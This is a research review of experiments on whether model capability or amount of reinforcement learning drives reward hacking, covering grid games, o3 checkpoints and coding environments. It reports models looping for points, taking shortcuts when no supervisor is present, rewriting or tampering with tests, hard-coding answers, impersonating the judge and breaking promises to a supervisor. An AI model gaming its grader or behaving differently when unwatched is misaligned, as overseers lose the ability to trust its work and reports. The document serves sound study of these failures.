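Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted small grid-based games for language models. A model reads the grid as text and chooses to move up, down, left or right. Some of the games have an observed reward, which the model receives, and a hidden reward, which reflects what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, the model should complete laps but earns points for entering arrow tiles, so it can score by stepping back and forth over one arrow. In Absent Supervisor, the model can take a forbidden shortcut, and the observed reward includes a penalty for the shortcut only if a supervisor is present.

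Çağatan and Zhao first tested four larger models without any training on the games:

| Model | Boat Race, observed | Boat Race, hidden | Absent Supervisor, observed | Absent Supervisor, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 | 14.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 | 22.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |

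A stronger model avoided the exploit in Boat Race but not in Absent Supervisor. In Boat Race, the thinking version of Qwen completed laps, while GPT-5-mini repeated the back-and-forth loop. In Absent Supervisor, all four models had gaps of 13.5 to 17.1 points between observed and hidden reward, even though some were much better at the game than others.

These are released models with different training, so this comparison has the problems described in the previous section. The prompts also left out the purpose of each game, so a model that failed to pursue it can't be said to have cheated. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward in Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0, so part of the apparent hacking was a misunderstanding. The new score was still less than half of what the thinking version achieved without that instruction.

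A model can also get a good hidden score because it misunderstands the environment. In a game that tests whether an agent lets itself be switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the switch-off tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on four of the games, with the same hyperparameters for every size. Before RL, all four sizes scored near the bottom. The 14-billion-parameter model's hidden reward in Boat Race was −28.7, about the same as the smallest model's −29.2, and in Absent Supervisor it scored the lowest of the four. The larger models may have had more potential, but they were not measurably more capable on these games at the start.

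After RL, every size used the back-and-forth loop in Boat Race. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward settled at about 22 and the hidden reward near zero. In Absent Supervisor, the smaller models ended with a hidden reward near zero. Two of the three 7-billion runs reached about 10 hidden and 25 observed, and the 14-billion model reached about 25 hidden and 40 observed. Çağatan and Zhao say that the gap narrowed at 14 billion, but these rounded figures give a gap of about 15 points at both sizes. The larger model played better without becoming any less willing to take the shortcut. (The 14-billion runs on these two games stopped before they had converged, so their final values are uncertain.)

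Çağatan and Zhao argue that the models' initial competence is the problem, because it leads them to the nearest reward before they have explored anything else. The Boat Race figures suggest instead that the smaller models weren't competent enough to find the honest strategy. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an observed reward of 24.1 from honest laps, slightly more than the 22 or so that the smaller models earned from the looping exploit. RL could therefore have reinforced honest laps if the smaller models had ever sampled one.

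Island Navigation, another of the games, shows the same weakness without any reward hacking, since its observed reward is the true objective. The smaller models mistook water for the goal and learned to end the game quickly by drowning. One 14-billion-parameter run learned to reach the real goal, but the other runs at that size did not do so reliably.

### Why the studies point in different directions

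More capable models exploited the reward more than less capable ones in several of Pan and colleagues' simulations, less in the image study, and about as much in Gao and colleagues' experiments. These results are compatible because the environments differed in what they rewarded most.

In the traffic simulation, blocking the ramp earned more than any honest way of driving, so an agent that was better at finding high-scoring behaviour was more likely to find the hack. In the image study, a model that could recognise benign requests earned more by answering them than by refusing, so the same improvement made over-refusal less likely. Capability seems to push a model towards whatever scores best, and it only reduces hacking if honest work scores at least as well as the exploit and the model can do that work. In Boat Race, honest work scored at least as well, but the models that Çağatan and Zhao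 trained could not do it.

The difficulty of the exploit also matters. Models of every size can refuse a request, insert a favourite word or step back and forth, but only the larger networks adopted the traffic exploit, so it was evidently harder to find. However, these environments also differ in many other ways, and none of the studies varied the difficulty of an exploit while keeping the honest task the same.

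Whether an effect appears can depend on when it is measured. Bhaskar and colleagues would have reported a large effect of thinking at step 70 and almost none at step 100. Similarly, when Çağatan and Zhao added a prompt that encouraged exploration in Absent Supervisor, the model took longer to settle on the shortcut but still settled on it. Capability may mostly affect how soon hacking begins when the exploit is easy and the grader rewards it, but if only a capable model can find the exploit, the difference could persist however long the smaller model trains. A single hack rate measured after a fixed number of steps cannot distinguish between these cases. Recording when hacking begins, as Deng and colleagues do, is more informative, provided that the runs are long enough for the slower models to start hacking.

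## What happens when the same model receives more reinforcement learning?

Training several sizes of model with one recipe varies capability and keeps the RL roughly constant. Researchers can also vary the amount of RL and keep the starting model the same, by testing checkpoints from different points in one RL run. The checkpoints share an architecture and a pretraining run, so if a later one cheats more than an earlier one, something about the RL must have caused the increase.

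Capability usually grows during RL too, as it did in the MiMo-V2.6 runs, where DeepSWE scores rose. Comparing checkpoints therefore estimates the total effect of RL, not its effect at fixed capability. The training tasks may also change during a run, as when Cursor added harder problems partway through.

When the learning rate changes during a run, checkpoints the same number of steps apart can be separated by different amounts of training. Deng and colleagues, for example, lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve. If such a schedule falls to zero by the end of the run, the first quarter of the steps accounts for nearly half of the summed learning rate and the last quarter for only about 2.5%. Two late checkpoints a hundred steps apart could therefore be almost the same.

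### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues applied the checkpoint design to OpenAI's o3. They measured reward-seeking, a model's tendency to act on what it believes the grader rewards, at four checkpoints, from early to late, in the capabilities-focused run without safety training.

Reward-seeking is hard to observe directly. One model may write good code because users want it and another because the grader rewards it, but the two will behave identically as long as the grader rewards good code. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

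Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable, because the model may disbelieve it or realise it is being tested. In one transcript, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was told that the user and the grader preferred different coding styles, treated this as a test, and wrote the code in the user's preferred style. Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and forum threads written as if some claim were true. Their documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI model acting on it, so the model could not copy the behaviour from them.

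Changing only the model's belief about the grader would still leave the results ambiguous, because the model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. The documents therefore give the grader and another authority conflicting preferences. For example, one copy of the model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, while a second copy learns the reverse.

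Let $p_1$ be the rate at which the first copy uses double quotation marks, and $p_2$ the rate for the second. The log-odds gap is:

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference. If the first copy uses double quotation marks 80% of the time and the second 40%, the gap in log-odds is 1.39 − (−0.41), or about 1.8. Log-odds are useful because a rate already near 0 or 100% has little room to move. Højmark and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count to avoid infinite values.

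The experiment used three style choices that have no right answer: which type of quotation mark to use, whether to build lists with loops or a more compact notation, and whether code catches errors or stops at them. The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, which served as a control. Three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions for each pair made 36 fine-tuned copies per checkpoint. Each copy then wrote code in 14 sets of tasks.

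To validate the method, they first trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The gaps identified the right authority in almost every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four task sets. The unmodified model already leaned that way, so the method is probably better at detecting a change between two checkpoints than at identifying whom a single checkpoint tries to please.

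### What changed over the o3 run

On average across the 14 task sets, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The increase was much less consistent in individual task sets. These are the estimated probabilities that the gap grew:

| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against OpenAI's leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
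| Coding with a promise to keep or break | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Agentic coding exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These figures measure confidence that the gap grew, not how much it grew. The agentic exercises are the closest of the four to ordinary coding work, and they show no clear increase. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the model may recall the documents less often there, or that the setting elicits less reward-seeking. Gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little, although the gap between users and EU law probably grew (probability 0.98).

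A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. To finish a programming task, the model needed a restricted tool, and to get the necessary permissions it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, with log-odds gaps calculated from the published rates:

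| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Before document training, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition. Learning that the grader rewards honesty therefore accounted for most of the gap between the two sets of documents, even though the documents that taught this also said leadership wanted the task finished. For the early checkpoint, both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, possibly because both drew attention to honesty. The late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early checkpoint in another task, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report.

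### Could greater capability explain the o3 trend?

A later checkpoint might learn the documents' contents better or recall them more often during a task. Either would widen the gap without changing whose preferences the model follows.

I think the small changes in the other pairs only partly answer this objection. Suppose both checkpoints follow the grader over users whenever they recall the documents, and treat users and leadership equally. If the early checkpoint recalls the documents in 10% of rollouts and the late one in 50%, the difference in rates between the two copies will be five times as large at the late checkpoint for the grader and users, but will stay at zero for users and leadership. Better recall would then produce a trend only in comparisons with the grader.

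An appendix to the paper tests several explanations of this kind:

| Possible explanation | Check | How well the check answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoints learned the documents better | Direct questions about the documents, which every checkpoint answered accurately | Well for direct questions, less well for coding, where recall became more accurate on most of the added tasks |
| They recall the documents more often | Analysis of only those rollouts whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly | Partly, because very few early rollouts remained |
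| They reason for longer | Comparison of rollouts with similar amounts of reasoning | Fairly well |
| They find the documents about graders more believable than the others | Realism ratings by the early and late checkpoints, which fell by similar amounts for all authorities | Weakly, because a stated rating may not reflect what the model absorbed |
| Better programmers associate code more closely with graders | No direct test, but the trend also appeared in ten tasks built around ethical conflicts | Weakly |

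The share of rollouts that mentioned the documents' claims did rise, from about 1% to 11% among those with the most reasoning in the ten added tasks. When Højmark and colleagues kept only rollouts that recalled the claims correctly, the average gap still grew against each of the three authorities, with a probability of at least 0.997. But this filter kept no more than 1.1% of the early checkpoint's rollouts on any added task, and none on several, so the result comes from only seven or eight of the 14 task sets. Early rollouts that recall the documents may also be unusual in other ways, so the filter could introduce bias.

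None of these checks compares checkpoints that are equally good at solving tasks. A more capable checkpoint might better understand what a grader is, or work out more reliably which behaviour will satisfy it, even if both checkpoints remember the documents equally well. The study is good evidence that this RL run increased reward-seeking on the tested tasks, but it can't show how much of the increase would have occurred without the gain in capability.

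It also covers only one RL run, with one fine-tuned model for each combination of beliefs. Repeating one of these fine-tunings five times on a smaller model gave final rates between 82% and 86%, so chance variation is probably small compared with the largest gaps. That range is a lower bound on the variation, because any two of the five document collections shared more than 80% of their contents.

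### Reasoning about graders and exploiting them

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) had earlier studied the model's written reasoning during the same run. Højmark and colleagues report that this earlier study found that reasoning about graders became more common as RL continued. So did "metagaming", a broader category of reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's story. The two studies agree, but they are not independent, because they examine the same run and Schoen and Nitishinskaya also co-authored the later paper.

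A model can work out what the grader wants and then ignore it, or act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues therefore measured behaviour instead of relying on that reasoning. On the team's own tests for provoking reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints differed very little, mentioning the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and acting to satisfy it in 39–42%. Tests that make the grader conspicuous may elicit this behaviour at any stage of training.

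Højmark and colleagues write that, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. These findings make it less likely that the o3 trend is peculiar to OpenAI, though Fable 5 presumably also became more capable during training.

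None of this measures how the hack rate changed over the o3 run. As discussed earlier, a model can learn a narrow trick that produces hacking without reward-seeking. A model can also seek reward without hacking, for example by writing double quotation marks to score higher with its grader. If the grader were sound, doing the task properly might be the easiest way for such a model to get a high score.

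Reward hacking and shifting towards a grader's preference seem to be connected. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained gpt-oss-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, with RL on coding tasks until both learned to modify the tests. Højmark and colleagues then measured how far each model's use of compact list notation shifted towards the grader's preference. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

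Each hacking model started from the model it was compared with, so the extra training must have caused the increase in reward-seeking. But no third version received the same amount of RL with tests it couldn't modify, so we can't tell whether reward-seeking grew because the RL rewarded hacks or because there was more RL.

### When hacking takes over a training run

Deng and colleagues measured hacking itself in 325 RL runs with 33 recipes. Each recipe combined a starting model (Qwen3 with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters), a problem order, a learning rate and a number of rollouts per problem. Their data show that more RL can make hacking start earlier or later, depending on what a developer changes.

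More rollouts per problem can make hacking start at an earlier step, but each step then uses more training data. Suppose hacking takes over at step 100 in a run with 16 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, after 25,600 rollouts in total. With 64 rollouts per problem, the model reaches that total at step 25. If hacking took over at step 50 in this second run, that would be 50 steps earlier than in the first run but after twice as many rollouts.

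The learning rate matters as well. Most runs used a peak rate of 0.00007, but one recipe for the larger model used 0.00003. Both ways of predicting the onset for that recipe had an error of zero, probably because none of its runs reached the onset. Deng and colleagues recorded the final step as the onset in such cases. If none reached it, the lower learning rate kept hacking below half of rollouts for the whole run, even with the same number of steps and rollouts.

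The order of the training problems had a large effect on when hacking began. Deng and colleagues built a simulator of how hacking spreads during training and used it to choose four orders that should delay the onset. In real runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary orders of the same problems. Before the onset, the models also wrote correct code without hacking at a rate 4.7% higher in relative terms. Two models that had received the same amount of RL by every simple measure could therefore differ at a given step, with one hacking in most rollouts and the other not.

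Even runs with identical recipes varied considerably. For each of eight recipes on the larger model, Deng and colleagues ran the training ten times and repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five. The median onset in one group differed from that in the other by 23.5% on average, or about 27% without the low-learning-rate recipe. For individual recipes, the difference ranged from 9% when easy problems came first to 45% when the problems most prone to hacking came last. A difference between a single pair of runs could therefore easily be due to chance.

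### Why a higher initial hack rate need not bring hacking forward

Competition between hacks and correct solutions may help explain why, in the runs of Deng and colleagues, a model that hacked more before RL could reach the onset later. Suppose that each training step multiplies the probability of every rewarded behaviour on a problem by the same factor, until nothing else is left. The final share of hacks then depends on the starting ratio of hacks to correct solutions:

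| Starting model | Hacks before RL | Correct before RL | Final share of hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% | 2 / 32, or 6% |
| B | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.5 / 0.6, or 83% |

Model A starts with four times as many hacks but never reaches the onset on this problem, whereas model B does.

In real training, learning on one problem affects the others. The simulator estimates how strongly a hack on one problem encourages hacks elsewhere. In the environment that displayed example tests, the three problems with the strongest influence all had shortcut solutions, and the solution to the top-ranked problem hard-coded the answers to particular inputs. Hard-coding was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong code that happened to pass the examples, but it eventually dominated. How well a trick carries over to new problems may matter more than how often the model uses it at first.

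Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, then gave it the 4-billion-parameter model's rates of correct, hacking and other answers before RL. It predicted the larger model's median onset with an average error of 11.3% across the eight recipes. Much of the effect of size on onset may therefore come from those starting rates, and the training dynamics afterwards may be similar at both sizes. This could be tested by using the simulator to predict the larger model's onset from the smaller model's starting rates. A much worse prediction would show that the starting rates account for the difference.

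### The same training on less data

Step counts can also be misleading when two runs use different amounts of data. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was correct, and its verdict was the reward. The judge did not change during training.

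The trained model soon learned to fool this judge. It inserted comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or an opposing debater. This happened in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all cases by 60%. The judge became less able to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. (The main purpose of the study was to show that adding a trained critic reduces this problem, which it did.)

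Kenton and colleagues also trained on a random 20% of the problems, keeping every other setting the same. If the number of steps and the batch size stay fixed, each remaining problem appears five times as often. Training reward rose faster, and they concluded that smaller datasets lead to faster hacking.

After an initial period, the judge's reward on held-out problems rose more slowly than it had with the full dataset, and accuracy on them was worse. The extra repetition therefore sped up learning on the training problems, including how to persuade the judge, but part of what the model learned did not carry over to new problems. A hack rate measured on the training problems could differ from one measured on new problems.

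The two runs would be indistinguishable by number of steps or rollouts. This matters for checkpoint studies because a developer can extend a run by repeating old tasks or adding new ones.

Kenton and colleagues also compared the judge with an answer checker, which tested whether the final answer matched the correct one. Reducing the data produced a much larger gap between training and held-out reward under the checker than under the judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each problem. If so, a model can learn a hack from a few problems and use it on many others, which fits the runs of Deng and colleagues, where hacks spread between problems.

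### Equal training against a sound grader

One way to keep capability roughly fixed is to train two copies of the same model with the same problems, algorithm and number of steps, but give one a flawed grader that rewards hacking and the other a sound grader. If only the copy with the flawed grader learns to hack, neither the amount of RL nor practice on the task is enough to explain the hacking.

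The forum post *Steering RL Training* reports such a comparison, in an environment very similar to the test-rigging one used by Deng and colleagues. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on LeetCode problems for 200 steps, in two versions of the environment. The model could replace the run_tests() function that evaluated its code in only one of them. They trained three models in each version, then tested all six on problems where they could replace the function and it had a randomly chosen name.

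The starting model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of cases. After training with the loophole, the models hacked in about 79% of cases, and in another 14% they gave a correct answer but still tried to replace the tests. Models trained for the same number of steps without the loophole hacked in about 0% of cases. RL led to this exploit only when the grader rewarded it.

This difference is hard to attribute to greater skill at the task, because the models that hacked were probably no better at it. In some runs with the loophole, correct answers became less common towards the end as hacks replaced them.

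The researchers also kept the loophole but used a perfect detector to keep training from reinforcing hacks. When they subtracted reward for each hack, the hack rate stayed at about 0%. When they instead excluded hacks from the training updates, it rose to 0.9%, apparently because the model still learned related behaviour, such as writing its own tests alongside a correct solution. Both methods produced models that were better at programming than those trained without the loophole. These models could sample the hack during training and became more capable, yet they rarely used it, which further suggests that reinforcement was the decisive factor.

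A grader has to be very reliable to count as sound. When the researchers made the detector err 10% of the time and still penalised the rollouts it flagged, the average hack rate was 15%, and hacking took over one of the three runs.

Kenton and colleagues also trained the same starting model against the judge and against the answer checker. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 77.3% with the checker and 72.6% with the judge, so this method can fail to hold capability fixed. A model learns the task better from a sound grader, so the copy that hacks less may also be more skilled, and a researcher could mistake the effect of skill for an effect of the grader. The comparison is also less precise than the one in *Steering RL Training*, because it has three runs for the judge but only one for the checker. The checker isn't perfectly sound either, because it accepts correct answers reached by faulty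 reasoning.

In the same number of steps, a copy trained with a flawed grader may also move further from its starting point than one trained with a sound grader, especially when the problems are hard. As in the earlier GRPO example, when no rollout solves a problem honestly, the model learns nothing from it under the sound grader, but a single hack produces a strong update under the flawed one.

Both copies receive the same amount of RL, so this design isolates the effect of what the grader rewards and doesn't show whether more RL increases hacking. To study that, a researcher would have to test both copies after several lengths of training. If hacking increased with training under the flawed grader but stayed flat under the sound one, the cause would be the accumulated rewards for hacking. If it increased under both, something more general about RL, or the capability that comes with it,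 would have to be contributing.

### Raising capability without reinforcement learning

A second approach is to train one copy of a model with RL and another by imitation. The researcher fine-tunes the second copy on honest solutions, verified by a strict grader, until it matches the first copy's score on tasks that neither can hack. If both copies hack equally often in a hackable environment, the gain in capability may be enough to explain the hacking. If the copy trained with RL hacks more, capability as measured by that score cannot explain the difference.

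The main weakness is that a model that has imitated thousands of honest solutions may have learned to respond honestly to programming tasks, as well as how to solve them. It may therefore hack less than an equally skilled model without that training, and the comparison would then exaggerate the effect of RL. Testing the imitating copy on tasks that it can't solve honestly, where the examples offer less guidance, would partly address this.

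The source of the solutions matters too. If they come from another model that has had a lot of RL, the copy may pick up that model's tendency to hack along with its skill, even from solutions that contain no hacks. If they come from the model itself and a grader selects the successful ones, the researcher has in effect reintroduced outcome-based training. Solutions written by people avoid both problems, but they may be too few, or too different in style from the model's own, to raise its score enough.

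Verification also has to catch nearly every hack. The *Countdown-Code* experiments suggest that undetected hacks among the "honest" solutions could spoil the comparison if the copy later received any RL.

Finally, two copies of a model with equal scores may still have different abilities. RL tends to make a model more reliable at what it can already do, while imitation can add solutions it would not have found by itself. Copies with the same pass@1 might therefore differ in pass@16 or in their skill at finding exploits. Matching them on several measures would help, but each added measure makes it harder to find a point in training where the copies match on all of them.

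### Matching checkpoints on tasks they cannot hack

A researcher can search existing runs for checkpoints with equal capability but different amounts of RL, instead of training a special comparison model. Suppose one run reaches a 40% success rate on unhackable tasks after 50 steps and another reaches it after 150. If the first checkpoint hacks in 5% of rollouts and the second in 20%, the extra RL might explain the 15-point gap, but success rate can't, since it is the same for both.

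But something must have made the second run slower, perhaps a weaker starting model, a lower learning rate or harder problems, and any of these could also affect hacking. This is the collider problem described earlier. Runs that start from the same model and differ only in the order of their problems would be easier to compare than runs from different models, although the order affects hacking too.

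The test's precision also limits how closely checkpoints can be matched. With 200 tasks and a success rate of about 40%, the difference between two checkpoints has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points, so two that appear equal may not be. With 2,000 tasks, the margin is about 3 points. Choosing the closest match from many checkpoints increases the risk of a false match, because some will score similarly only by chance.

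The tasks have to measure what a model can do when it isn't hacking. A model that has learned to rely on rigged tests may stop trying to solve problems, and its score on the training tasks will then understate its ability. *Steering RL Training* therefore measures performance on problems without the loophole. Even there, a model may keep writing useless tests, so a lower score could reflect a change in what it attempts, a loss of skill, or both.

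When capability plateaus within a single run, checkpoints from the plateau are naturally matched on capability. In Kenton and colleagues' answer-checker run, accuracy on held-out problems appears to have levelled off before training was 40% complete. Later checkpoints had different amounts of RL but about the same accuracy, and they shared a starting model and recipe. If a run with a flawed grader plateaued similarly while its hack rate kept rising, improvement at the task could not explain the rise.

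A model's skill at finding exploits could still grow during a plateau, so a researcher would need to measure it separately, such as by asking each checkpoint to find flaws in a grader. A flat hack rate would also be hard to interpret if the learning rate had fallen close to zero by then, because the later checkpoints would have received many more steps but very little additional training.

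## What else has to be held constant?

Two models can match on honest skill and on the amount of RL and still differ in ways that change how often they hack. The exploit may be easy for one model to find but not for the other. One model's training data may have included examples of hacks, or the models may come from different families or have had different amounts of safety training. The detector may also miss more of one model's hacks. Any of these differences can be mistaken for an effect of capability or RL.

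### How hard the exploit is to find

Measuring how exploit difficulty affects reward hacking requires changing the exploit while keeping the honest task the same. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (May 2026) describes such an experiment with text games. The researchers planted exploits in a small simulated file system that comes with each game. The software records every use of an exploit, so nobody has to judge whether a rollout was a hack.

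Five models played Wordle, in which the player has to guess a five-letter word. The only exploit was to read a file containing the answer, which the researchers placed at one of six levels of difficulty:

| Level | Where the answer was |
|---|---|
| 0 | In the model's home folder, with its location stated in the prompt |
| 1 | In the home folder among other files, with no mention in the prompt |
| 2 | One folder down |
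| 3 | Two folders down, with decoys at every level |
| 4 | In a larger file system with more decoys |
| 5 | As in level 4, but encrypted, with the key in a separate folder |

Each model had 30 attempts per level. For GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the hack rate fell steadily as the file became harder to find. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file in every attempt at level 0 and in none at any higher level.

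Lack of skill can't explain that drop, because finding the file at level 1 takes only one command to list the folder's contents. Either the two models did not look around unless the prompt pointed to the file, or they took the mention of the file as permission to read it. Their hack rate falls from the highest possible at level 0 to the lowest possible at level 1, so a study that used only one level could rank them as the most or the least prone to hacking, depending on the level it chose.

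Model rankings also change with the kind of exploit. On the benchmark's leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 read hidden solutions in 29.1% of trajectories and Kimi K2.5 in 1.8%. In two-player games where a model could read its opponent's private instructions, o3 never did, while Kimi K2.5 did in 31.4% of games.

The practical control is to plant the same exploit at several levels of difficulty and report the hack rate at each. If a capable model hacks more than a weak one only at the difficult levels, the likely reason is that it is better at finding exploits. If it also hacks more at level 0, where every model can read the file, the two models probably differ in their propensity to hack.

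### A fixed task is not equally hard for every model

The same five models also played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle at five levels of difficulty. The researchers cut the guesses allowed in Wordle from six to two, raised the number of disks in Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and increased the random moves used to shuffle the 15-puzzle from 5 to 50. The hack rate rose with difficulty for most models and games, as it did in Thaman's hard variants. Each model played each game only ten times per level, so the overall trend is more reliable than the change from one level to the next.

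Making a task harder can also make the exploit more valuable. In Tower of Hanoi, a planted bug lets the player put a larger disk on a smaller one. This cuts the minimum number of moves from 7 to 5 in the easiest version, which has three disks, and from 127 to 13 in the hardest, which has seven. A longer game also gives a weak model more chances to trigger the bug by accident, which the researchers acknowledge can happen. Game length can't explain an increase in exploitation in Wordle, where the harder versions have fewer turns.

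Task difficulty complicates comparisons between model sizes, because a task that is hard for a small model may be easy for a large one. Suppose a small model solves 20% of a set of tasks and a large one solves 80%, and each hacks a quarter of the tasks it can't solve. Their hack rates are 20% and 5%. If each model instead gets tasks that it solves half the time, both hack 12.5% of them, and the apparent effect of capability disappears.

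Both comparisons are valid, but they answer different questions. Fixing the task shows the effect of replacing a weak model with a strong one in the same job. Fixing the honest success rate shows the effect of also giving the strong model harder tasks, which is closer to how developers choose training tasks. The second comparison is harder to do well because the strong model's tasks may come with different graders. Using one task with adjustable difficulty and the same planted exploit avoids part of this problem, although the exploit may still be worth more in the harder version, as in Tower of Hanoi.

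Task difficulty has to be held constant because it can change whether the more capable of two models hacks more or less than the other. *From Rebound to Remedy* trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their code. Phi-4-mini was the better programmer, solving 15.2% of held-out problems after RL without this loophole, compared with 6.8% for Llama. When both models trained with the loophole on medium and hard problems, Phi-4-mini ended up with the higher hack rate, 99.9% against 78.9%. When they trained on easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while Llama still turned to hacking.

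The two models come from different families, so capability may not be the only reason for the contrast. But the researchers also varied the reward for honest work directly, by capping how many of the 256 rollouts in each step could contribute to the update as correct solutions. Lowering this cap from 50 to 10 made hacking take over earlier in both models, with the problems and exploit unchanged. A study of model size could use such a cap to give a small and a large model equal reinforcement for honest solutions. The models would still differ in skill, but the comparison would show how much of the difference in hacking comes from the large model's more frequent honest rewards.

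Other experiments also link harder problems to more hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B ten times in each setting and found that including easier problems reduced hacking. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom wanted models of 7 to 120 billion parameters to learn to hack. The more capable models did so more consistently after the team switched to much harder problems, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%. A reader who saw only the results on the easier problems might have concluded that capability protects against hacking.

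### Hacks the model has already seen

A model may also hack because its earlier training included examples of hacking. *Countdown-Code* (March 2026) tests this with an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file for its answer and the file containing the test. A rollout counts as a hack if the test passes even though the arithmetic is wrong.

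OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example solutions for fine-tuning, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as developers commonly do. Fewer than 190 of these (about 1.2%) had passed only because o4-mini tampered with the files. These examples led models to hack during RL, when RL alone had not. The two most affected models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reached peak hacking rates of 80–90%.

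A control run supports a causal interpretation. The researchers removed the hacks from the examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest and repeated the RL. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly. Both runs used the same number of RL steps, so anyone comparing them without accounting for the fine-tuning data could have mistaken the effect of fewer than 190 examples for a difference between models.

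The hacking also carried over to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems on which the models had not trained. The researchers showed each model up to three tests per problem and used an AI judge to identify hacks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hack rate rose from 3% before fine-tuning to 38% after RL, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rose from 4% to 41%. Qwen3-8B's rate was still 3% after fine-tuning but reached 17% after RL. A low hack rate after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the fine-tuning data was harmless.

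These HumanEval rates are shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests, not of all rollouts. The researchers chose this denominator so that a model would not look honest just because it was too weak to pass anything. However, it makes the rate depend on capability in another way. If two models each hack 5 problems out of 100, and one solves 5 others honestly while the other solves 45, their rates are 50% and 10%. Also reporting hacks as a share of all rollouts would show that both models hacked equally often.

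The experiment could also mislead someone looking for an effect of model size. After fine-tuning on the 1.2% mixture, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B had hack rates below 20% during RL, far below those of the two larger Qwen models. But Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, although one sentence in the paper suggests that every model learned to hack. The researchers also updated all the weights of the smaller models but trained the larger ones with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 examples of which at least 5% were hacks, its hack rate reached about 80%, so its earlier low rate was evidently due more to the data than to a lack of ability.

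Training a model on descriptions of hacks, without any demonstrations, may be enough for it to learn to use them during RL. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 70,000 invented articles and papers describing three exploits, then briefly instruction-tuned them for chat. The models almost never used the exploits before RL, but both sizes of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, learned to use them during RL with no hint in the prompt. Running the same RL on Olmo models not trained on the articles would show how much the articles contributed.

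EleutherAI modified Qwen3-8B using the same articles plus about 3,000 documents on the exploits in its own test environment. The model card, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* (2026), compares the modified model with the original before any further RL, using a prompt that asks for hacks. The modified model exploited the grader in 2.1% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for the original, but solved only 7.9% of problems honestly, compared with 15.3%. The documents mostly made it use three kinds of exploit that the original already used, so they seem to have raised its inclination to hack more than its skill.

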